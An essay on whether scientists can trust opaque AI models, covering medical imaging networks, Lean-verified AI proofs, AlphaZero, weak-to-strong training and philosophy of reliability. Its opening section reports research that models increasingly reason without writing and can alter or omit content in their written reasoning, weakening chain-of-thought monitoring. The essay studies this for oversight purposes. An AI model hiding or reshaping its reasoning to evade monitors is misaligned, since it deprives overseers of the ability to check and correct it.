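Planted cues test whether a model's written reasoning leaves something out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer required, and treats faithfulness as a separate matter. How much a model needs to write also matters. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the text has to include some of the reasoning that produces the answer. As models need less writing, this reason for trusting the text weakens.

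The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses mathematics problems to test how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

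OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, traces this ability partly to how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N],

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave each of them a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes in design have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Since developers lower perplexity in order to make models more capable, they are likely to keep weakening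 the link between the answer and the text.

Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about their reasoning, and took this as good news for anyone who relies on reading it. That changed quickly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when the reasoning was roughly a thousand tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking altered it as instructed in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found recent models better at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

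These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. Инк, a Russian business magazine, notes that a model's control over its written reasoning doesn't prove that it intends to deceive, and that in some of OpenAI's tests the models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can oversee a model.

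For image classification, the first finding matters more. The two astronomers in the lens finding challenge took about a second per image, and convolutional networks classify galaxies without writing anything. A language model probably doesn't need sentences to tell a round source from a streak either. Written reasoning is most informative on long problems that a model can't solve without it, and a quick visual judgement is nearly the opposite.

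### People also make up reasons

Psychologists planted cues in experiments on people long before language models existed. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and many then found the solution within a minute. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third reported that the swinging cord had helped.

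Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected this and other evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own experiments, 52 passers-by chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what would cause it, rather than by observing their own thinking.

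This experiment shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which individuals it influenced. Some of the people who picked the right-hand pair would have picked it wherever it lay, so they were correct to deny that its position influenced them. Researchers can test whether a cue changed a language model's answer by putting the same question to the same weights with and without the cue, which they can't do with a person who has already seen it.

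In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

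None of these people were experts judging images in their own field, so the rates may not carry over to astronomers. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately on what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but that explanations given afterwards are less reliable. An astronomer who spends ten minutes fitting a lens model may be able to describe the steps, but one who rejects an image in a second has few steps to describe and may build the reason afterwards from general knowledge of what lenses look like.

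### What questioning a person still provides

A reason that someone makes up afterwards can still be useful if it commits them to something others can check. If an expert calls a blue streak a lensed arc, others can ask where the second image should be. If the expert points to a spot on the other side of the galaxy and a deeper exposure shows nothing there, that is evidence against the claim, however the expert arrived at it.

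Language models can also answer follow-up questions, and their answers imply predictions. In the MeerLICHT examples, a source that appears only in the new image counts as an explosive event of high interest, while one that appears in both the new and reference images and has brightened counts as a variable star of low interest. Suppose Gemini's explanation for a high-interest rating is that the source is absent from the reference image. An astronomer could paste a star into that image, correct the difference image to match and run the model again. If the rating stayed high, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. This test resembles the sensitivity probes for lens finders, except that the astronomer uses the model's own answer to decide what to change. It could not reveal an influence that the answer left out.

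Astronomers could question a language model about thousands of images, which no human expert would tolerate. But they can't assume that it will classify later images consistently with its answers. A colleague who agrees that elongated sources are artefacts will normally try to apply that rule the next night, and others can object if the colleague doesn't. A language model's weights don't change when it outputs the same rule in a conversation. The astronomers can add the rule to the model's instructions, but they then have to test whether the model follows it, and test again whenever the developer updates the model.

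Responsibility is harder still to transfer. A specialist who approves a candidate for follow-up can lose colleagues' trust if the judgement was careless, and can be expected to correct the record. A model has no professional standing to lose, so the people who chose it and relied on it have to answer for its mistakes. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems people can't scrutinise undermine accountability. If an observatory spends half a night on a cosmic ray that Gemini described as a supernova, the astronomer in charge can defend their check of the description against the images, but can't defend the model's actual grounds for the classification without knowing what they were.

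## Models that are right where experts cannot judge

An astronomer can check Gemini's description of a supernova because a person can see the supernova too. On some tasks, people see nothing in the image that would help them judge the answer, yet a model is right far more often than chance. People can discover this only if they have another way to check the answers. Hospital records provide one for certain medical images, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. In chess, strong players can study a program's moves and try to learn from them. Where none of this is possible, people may have to train a model on labels that are worse than the answers they want from it.

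### Sex from retinal photographs

A fundus photograph shows the retina and other structures at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists don't learn to tell men's retinas from women's, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that they do no better than chance. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients and found that it could predict a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.97. The patients' records listed their sex, so the researchers could tell that the network was usually right without seeing the difference themselves.

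Later networks did less well. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.93 with 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Accuracy was 86.5% on held-out photographs from the same study but 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from hospital patients with a mixture of conditions, and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina.

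In the hospital photographs, Korot and colleagues' network was right about 85.4% of the healthy eyes but only 69.4% of those with disease in the fovea, the centre of the macula. They infer that the fovea matters to the network's predictions. Saliency maps have pointed to several places. Poplin's maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that, among patients with diabetic eye disease, the maps concentrated on the macula in women and on the disc and outer vessels in men. An earlier network, designed to show how much evidence each patch of the image contributes, had also linked the macula with women and the disc with men. This agreement about location is encouraging, but it doesn't tell an ophthalmologist which feature to look for there.

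Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, tried to identify which features a network used, as well as where they were in the image. They trained a network on 4,746 photographs and used saliency maps and similar tools only to suggest possible differences between men and women. They then measured each difference on 100 new photographs and retested the promising ones on another 400. The second test was needed because, at the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 tests will find a difference by chance when no difference exists.

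Five differences survived. In men, the area around the optic disc was slightly darker, and the other four all concerned a richer network of vessels. The largest was in the number of points where vessels meet or end, for which the average man and woman differed by d = 0.299 standard deviations. If a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in each sex, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For d = 0.299, this gives 0.58, which is barely better than guessing. If the five differences were independent, one could combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives a d of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.65. In fact, several of them measure much the same thing. An AUROC of 0.93 would require a d of about 2.1, so these differences can't account for most of what the best networks detect.

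Yamashita and colleagues started instead from about 40 measurements that clinicians already knew how to make, such as the shape of the disc and the paths of the vessels. Combining them gave an AUROC of 0.78 in young adults, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. Women's discs were more oval, for example, and their retinas reflected more green and blue light. This result is better than the five differences would give, and clinicians can understand every measurement behind it. But Delavari and colleagues point out that the researchers tested many measurements on the same data without correcting for chance findings, and that a network may not use any of them.

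Another approach is to generate altered photographs that raise or lower a classifier's score, then ask specialists what changed. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that this worked well for smoking, which was linked to wider veins, and high blood pressure, which was linked to narrower arteries. Both links matched known effects. For sex, the method linked male eyes with more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. The specialists suspected a peculiarity of the data, such as a difference in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women sampled.

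The feature therefore remains unknown, and it is more likely to be many weak features than one. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features as elusive, even with heat maps and quantitative analysis. The records justify trusting a network on patients like those in the test, but they don't explain why accuracy fell at the eye hospital.

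### Recorded race from X-rays

Not knowing the feature matters more when a network might use the information without anyone intending it to. In *Reading Race* (2021), Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, and her colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't tell from an X-ray. On chest X-rays, the AUROC was above 0.9, and it stayed high when they tested the networks on other hospitals' images. On chest CT scans, it was 0.92 for a single slice and 0.96 for the whole scan.

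The team first checked obvious explanations. Body mass index on its own predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses were little better, at 0.61. The team also tested bone density. Dense bone looks bright on an X-ray, so they capped the brightest pixels, which hardly affected the networks' performance.

They then removed different kinds of information from the images. Blurring, which removes fine detail, lowered performance only when it visibly degraded the picture. The opposite filter keeps fine detail and removes the broad pattern of light and dark. Networks could still predict race from pictures so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Masking parts of the image showed that no single region of the body accounted for the result.

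These tests are good at finding a feature that a network needs. But if fine texture and overall shape each contain enough information to predict race, removing either one leaves the other, and the score wouldn't fall much. The results suggest that the information is spread across the image in this way, which would explain why the team could rule out several candidates without finding how the network predicts race.

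In 2024, William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute found part of an explanation for how networks predict race from chest X-rays. On two public collections, the predictions shifted with how the X-ray was taken and processed, including the view and the contrast settings. Some of the signal may therefore resemble the hospital cues that networks used to predict pneumonia. These factors don't account for the whole signal, and the finding doesn't rule out differences in the patients' bodies.

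Gichoya and colleagues also tested a network that had learned to recognise whether X-rays came from the same patient. They could predict race from what it had learned for that task, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. A network trained to diagnose disease could pick up the same information and use it, and a doctor looking at the X-ray would have no way to notice. Hospitals can still compare the network's error rates for patients of different recorded races. That would reveal a harmful difference between the groups they test, but correcting it would be harder without knowing which feature caused it.

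### Proofs that a computer can check

A classifier's track record consists of answers about individual patients, and the next patient may be different. A mathematical proof settles every case its theorem covers, and people can verify it without knowing how anyone found it. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that it had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that PSI's research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run.

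The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits, where an algorithm is judged by how many times it reads the string. If a quantum algorithm reads the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits. According to the conjecture, if the value of such a polynomial varies substantially from one random string to another, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. PSI proved that some bit has an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶, where d is the degree.

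This lets an ordinary computer imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, puts the result into the polynomial, finds the next influential bit and continues until the polynomial's value hardly depends on the bits that remain. That value then approximates the probability that the quantum algorithm answers yes. The number of reads grows only as a fixed power of T, so on most random strings the quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage in reads.

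PSI wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step in the same way whether a person, a language model or a random search produced the proof. PSI's system may be as opaque as Zoobot, but its output contains the full argument for the theorem, while Zoobot outputs a number without an argument.

Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) lists what the check left for human readers. Someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the published conjecture. If the Lean version had defined "influence" wrongly, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. One of PSI's theorems also relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had translated into Lean, and the check did not cover the accompanying paper. But reading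 a statement and its definitions is far less work than checking the whole proof.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, accepts the proof but has not yet understood it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives as his reasons the Lean certificate and the fact that human experts have worked through the proof and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition. They were well prepared because they had proved a special case that August. In 2019, Aaronson wrote about an earlier attempt by people that turned out to contain a mistake.

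In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof had a certificate from the proof-checking software Lean, so mathematicians could be confident that the conjecture was true. But Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply when known results seemed to rule this out.

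Whether that is enough depends on what they want from a proof. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians simplified over years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will replace this process instead of contributing to it.

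Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, as they have done with difficult human proofs. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a single person must grasp a whole proof, but it doesn't fully answer the medallists, who worry about whether people will still interpret new results when they arrive faster than anyone can read them.

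Neither side's argument depends on the proofs being wrong. With a galaxy classifier, it is hard to separate the worry that the output may be false from the worry that people learn nothing from it. Lean largely removes the first worry but does not address the second. A programmer who only needs to know that a certain speedup is impossible can use the theorem as it stands, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to understand the proof. Even using a theorem requires some understanding of what it covers. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", although the theorem does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers by exploiting a repeating pattern.

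### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero has learned

For years, chess players have had to learn from programs stronger than themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and reached a level no human can match. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of what it had learned and teach it to people.

Before AlphaZero moves, it searches possible continuations, and its network converts each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along the continuation AlphaZero preferred with those along a worse one. They looked for a weighted sum of the numbers, called a direction, that was consistently higher along the better continuation. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and required most of its weights to be zero, so that it used as little of the network's activity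 as possible.

Most such directions would be useless to a chess player, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games, and kept concepts that fitted the activity on AlphaZero's games much better. Neither filter required anyone to put a concept into words.

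Four top grandmasters then worked without help on positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the final stage than in the first. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't have but can learn.

Four players is a very small sample. If each were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would improve one time in 16. Practising with unusual positions might also have helped, regardless of the concepts they were meant to teach. A comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers would have shown how much. The reference answers were AlphaZero's own moves, so strictly speaking the players learned to agree with it more often. This is a reasonable standard in chess, because anyone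 who doubts a move can play the position out many times and see who wins.

The players' improvement also doesn't prove that they had learned AlphaZero's concept. A grandmaster could notice that the program often gives up a pawn to restrict the opponent's pieces, and find more of its moves by using that rule, even if the direction in the network represents something else. The rule would still be real knowledge about chess, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what AlphaZero will do in positions where the rule and the concept lead to different moves.

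Astronomers could try something similar with the features that autoencoders extract from galaxy networks. They could show specialists galaxies that strongly activate an unfamiliar feature, then test whether the specialists can pick out new ones. Success would show that people can learn to recognise the feature. Astronomers would still need spectra or other evidence from outside the network to find out whether the feature means anything about galaxies, because there is no equivalent of playing a game to see who wins.

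### Training a strong model with weak labels

If people have no records, no proof and no way to test an answer directly, they may have only their own unreliable judgement to train a model with. This worries researchers who expect AI systems to do work that people can't evaluate. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

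They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, including all its mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which showed how well it could do with good supervision. The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

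where the student is the large model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the one trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the bad labels did no harm. In a test on everyday photographs, an old network called AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger network trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and one trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42%.

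A large student model can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from its earlier training, and the labels mainly have to indicate which of the things it can recognise is the one people want. If a supervisor mislabels a random 10% of lenses, no simple feature predicts the mistakes, and the student will probably learn to recognise lenses anyway. But if the supervisor rejects every lens with a small ring, "lens with a large ring" fits the labels better than "lens", and the student may learn that instead.

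Burns and colleagues found large differences between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as answering questions | more than 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with the strongest |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, rarely over 20% |

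They could improve the language results by letting the student overrule its supervisor. The new training formula was

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with weak label) + α × (mismatch with student's own best guess),

where α sets how much weight the student's own guess gets. With the largest difference between supervisor and student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A GPT-4 model with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. The formula strengthens whatever the student already tends to answer, though, so it would also strengthen a confident mistake.

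The experiment differs from human supervision in two ways, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Large models train on a huge amount of human writing, so a future model may imitate human errors much more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model. People can also already do the tasks in the experiment, so GPT-4 had probably seen many examples of them before it was trained on the weak labels. A model would have seen few or no examples of a task that no human can do. Both differences suggest that the published figures are too optimistic for tasks that experts cannot judge.

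Later work gives more reason for caution. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) repeated the photograph test with versions of AlexNet trained for different lengths of time. The student recovered much of the gap when its supervisor was nearly as good as the ceiling, but steadily less as the supervisor got worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the quality of the supervisor and the choice of training formula. It also warns against training for too long, because the student eventually copies the supervisor's mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to avoid some of this by using weak labels only for questions the student probably can't answer alone.

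One of the 2025 results might seem to offer a guarantee without correct labels. For models that predict quantities rather than classes, and under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

Anyone can measure the disagreement, but checking the assumptions requires the missing labels, because the assumptions concern how the true answers relate to the ones the student is able to give. If the assumptions fail, a large disagreement could equally mean that the student is wrong. Calculating the PGR also requires correct labels, to score the student, the supervisor and the ceiling. Researchers can measure it on tasks they already understand, but they then have to argue that the student would recover a similar share of the performance gap on tasks they don't understand.

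### Which faint galaxies astronomers can check

Many faint or distant galaxies pose the same problem as the retinal photographs, except that there is no record yet to check the classifier's answer against. A sharper telescope may later show whether a smudge has spiral arms, much as sharper images supplied SKICAT's labels, and a spectrum may confirm a gravitational lens. Astronomers can check a random sample instead of every galaxy. If they observed a random 100 of a network's faint candidates and confirmed 90, the share of all its faint candidates that are real would probably lie within about six percentage points of 90%.

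However, the sample has to be random, and astronomers tend to choose bright targets because faint ones take much longer to observe. A network could be right about 95% of the bright candidates and 50% of the faint ones. If astronomers took spectra only of the bright ones, they would measure 95% accuracy and have no evidence of how the network did on the faint ones.

Astronomy has no exact equivalent of the Lean kernel, because whether a galaxy is a lens can't be deduced from the pixels by fixed rules. A lens model comes closest, but even a successful one doesn't prove that gravity made the arcs.

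Astronomers may never observe some galaxies well enough to check a network's classification of them. A merger that ended billions of years ago may leave only faint traces, and no telescope can photograph the collision itself. Astronomers can train a network on simulated mergers, but then they have to trust the simulation. They can also take images of nearby galaxies with known shapes, shrink and dim them, add noise, and test whether the network still classifies them correctly. This is a useful test of how well the network classifies poor images, but distant galaxies appear as they were when the universe was younger, and many were clumpier and richer in gas than nearby ones. A network could do well on the dimmed images and still misclassify real distant galaxies, and astronomers would have no better observation to reveal the error.

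## Arguments over whether reliability is enough

A network's record on other galaxies may be the only reason to accept its classification of a distant galaxy that no telescope can observe any better. Some philosophers think that a reliable process justifies belief in its results even if nobody understands how it works. Others think that whether reliability is enough depends on what else scientists know, or on what they want to do with the result.

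### The case for trusting a good record

The philosopher Alvin Goldman compares ways of forming beliefs to espresso machines. A reliable machine that makes one good cup will probably make another, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call their view computational reliabilism. They hold that a belief is justified if it is based on the results of a reliable simulation. A reliable process can make mistakes, but it must tend to give far more true results than false ones.

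A simulation has too many steps for anyone to check, so the evidence of its reliability has to come from outside it. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods
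- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic

Goldman's original theory doesn't require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement at a second step, so a researcher who trusts a simulation because it passed some check needs reasons to trust the check. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

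*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends computational reliabilism to medical AI. In its example, hospital staff have good reason to trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program with a reliable record, even if they can't follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma don't think transparency solves the problem of justifying trust, because it usually means having a second program explain the first, and someone then has to justify trusting the second. That is a fair criticism of many explanations, but computational reliabilism has the same regress, since every check on reliability needs a further check.

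A more serious difficulty is that Durán and Formanek expect a process with a good record to be reliable again only in a *similar* situation. Suppose astronomers take spectra of a random 1,000 of a network's lens candidates and confirm 95% of them. An astronomer is then judging a candidate with a red arc, a small ring and a disc-shaped lens galaxy. If only 20 of the 1,000 had red arcs, and 12 of those were real, 60% may be a better estimate for this candidate than 95%. Small rings might give a third figure. Ten yes-or-no properties would divide the 1,000 candidates into 1,024 groups, with fewer than one candidate in each on average. The record is far too small to give a success rate for every group, so someone has to decide which properties matter, and that depends partly on which features the network uses.

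A reliabilist can reply that the 95% figure still holds on average for candidates from the same search, whatever features the network uses. This is correct and covers a lot of scientific work. It doesn't help with data from a new telescope or with an unusual candidate. Astronomers can use sensitivity probes in those cases, but if a probe shows that the network depends on colour, they have learned part of what its opacity had hidden.

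Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies with the setting. They note that the cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. They suggest adding transparency to the list of things that support reliability, although much of their paper argues that trust doesn't require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that their commentators' most prominent worry was about computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

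### Medicine without known mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarises the argument before criticising it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London thinks it matters more to patients that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" unless that preference benefits patients enough to outweigh the errors. Other philosophers add that doctors' minds are opaque too, and that people often invent reasons for their decisions.

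Explanations can also be wrong. Many people had plausible reasons to expect vitamin supplements to protect against cancer. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group, and the organisers stopped the trial early. A doctor who trusted the theory over the trial would have harmed patients.

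However, a trial like this measures what happens to patients, while a diagnostic network is usually judged by how often its diagnoses match labels. Hatherley and colleagues cite Thomas Grote's point that better diagnostic accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes. They also describe a study in which some medical staff wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, but others only wanted it to flag suspicious areas for a pathologist to examine. For the second use, knowing why the system flagged an area could be more useful than a small gain in accuracy.

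The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a network's images change with the scanner and the mix of patients, while an aspirin tablet contains the same compound in every hospital. Patients' responses to drugs vary too, but a network can use differences between hospitals, such as scanner settings, as clues to the diagnosis. The pneumonia network that could exploit such differences had an excellent record at the two sites that supplied its training data.

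London's argument still holds despite these differences if hospitals run proper trials comparing patients whose doctors use the network with patients whose doctors don't. A hospital with that evidence would have little reason to prefer a less effective system just because people could understand it. Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors may refuse to use a system they don't understand, so a less accurate system that they do understand could do more good. That gives developers a reason to care about explanations, but doctors' reluctance to use an opaque system doesn't make its answers less likely to be true.

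Durán and Jongsma also distinguish trusting a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program flags a premature baby as at risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the same risk estimate and still disagree about which harm to risk. A better track record for the program wouldn't settle that disagreement, and knowing which features it used might not either.

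### Evidence that connects the model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a model is usually link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Even a completely transparent model may need separate evidence before it can explain a real phenomenon. To study segregation, the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved a coin to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even with this low threshold, the board became segregated. Anyone can follow the rule, but the model shows only how segregation could arise. Researchers needed evidence about where people choose to live before they could use it to explain real cities, and Sullivan says they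 obtained some only many years later.

She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that for other diseases, the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

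One neural network compared photographs from dating sites and predicted which of two people was gay. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that links sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But the photographs also differed in grooming and pose, which those hormones don't explain, so the network's accuracy is evidence that the photographs differ but only very weak evidence about the cause.

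Doboszewski and Elder apply Sullivan's idea to the Hubble asteroid search. Astronomers already knew that a moving asteroid leaves a trail on an exposure, so they didn't need the classifier to establish that connection. Doboszewski and Elder contrast this with a network that estimated how much matter a simulated universe contained, to within about 10%, from a single galaxy. Its developers used about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. If real galaxies contain the same information, that would be an important discovery. But a network trained on one family of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on another, SIMBA, and vice versa. It was hard to tell whether the networks had learned something about galaxies or about how each program simulates them.

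The asteroid classifier may be as opaque as these networks, so opacity alone can't explain why astronomers trust one and not the other. But opacity makes link uncertainty harder to reduce. If people knew which property of the galaxy the network used, they could check whether the two programs simulate it differently, and whether either matches real galaxies.

Sullivan accepts part of this. She says a model must not be a black box "at the highest level", and gives the example of a classifier that separates wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. People can use saliency maps to rule out such cases. But then the evidence for the link depends on some knowledge of the network. Doctors' knowledge of moles supports the skin cancer network only if the network responds to the mole and not to a ruler beside it.

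Critics also object that sorting moles correctly is different from understanding why some become cancerous. Sullivan answers that a network can contribute to understanding when scientists combine it with what they already know, and that it may reveal new visual patterns to investigate. That seems right, although the existing science then supplies much of the explanation. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) continues the dispute and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its underlying mechanism.

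### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting it

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity matters mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, and much less when the output only suggests what to investigate. Philosophers call these the context of justification and the context of discovery, respectively.

Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians can describe a knot by algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called its signature, or by the geometry of the space around it. They suspected the two descriptions were connected but didn't know how, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A saliency calculation then showed that three of the measurements mattered most.

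The mathematicians combined those three into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. They found knots that broke the rule, corrected it and proved that

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³,

where σ is the signature, c is a fixed number, and the volume and r describe the space around the knot (r measures how narrow it gets). The proof doesn't depend on the network. If the 78% had been a fluke, the theorem would still be true.

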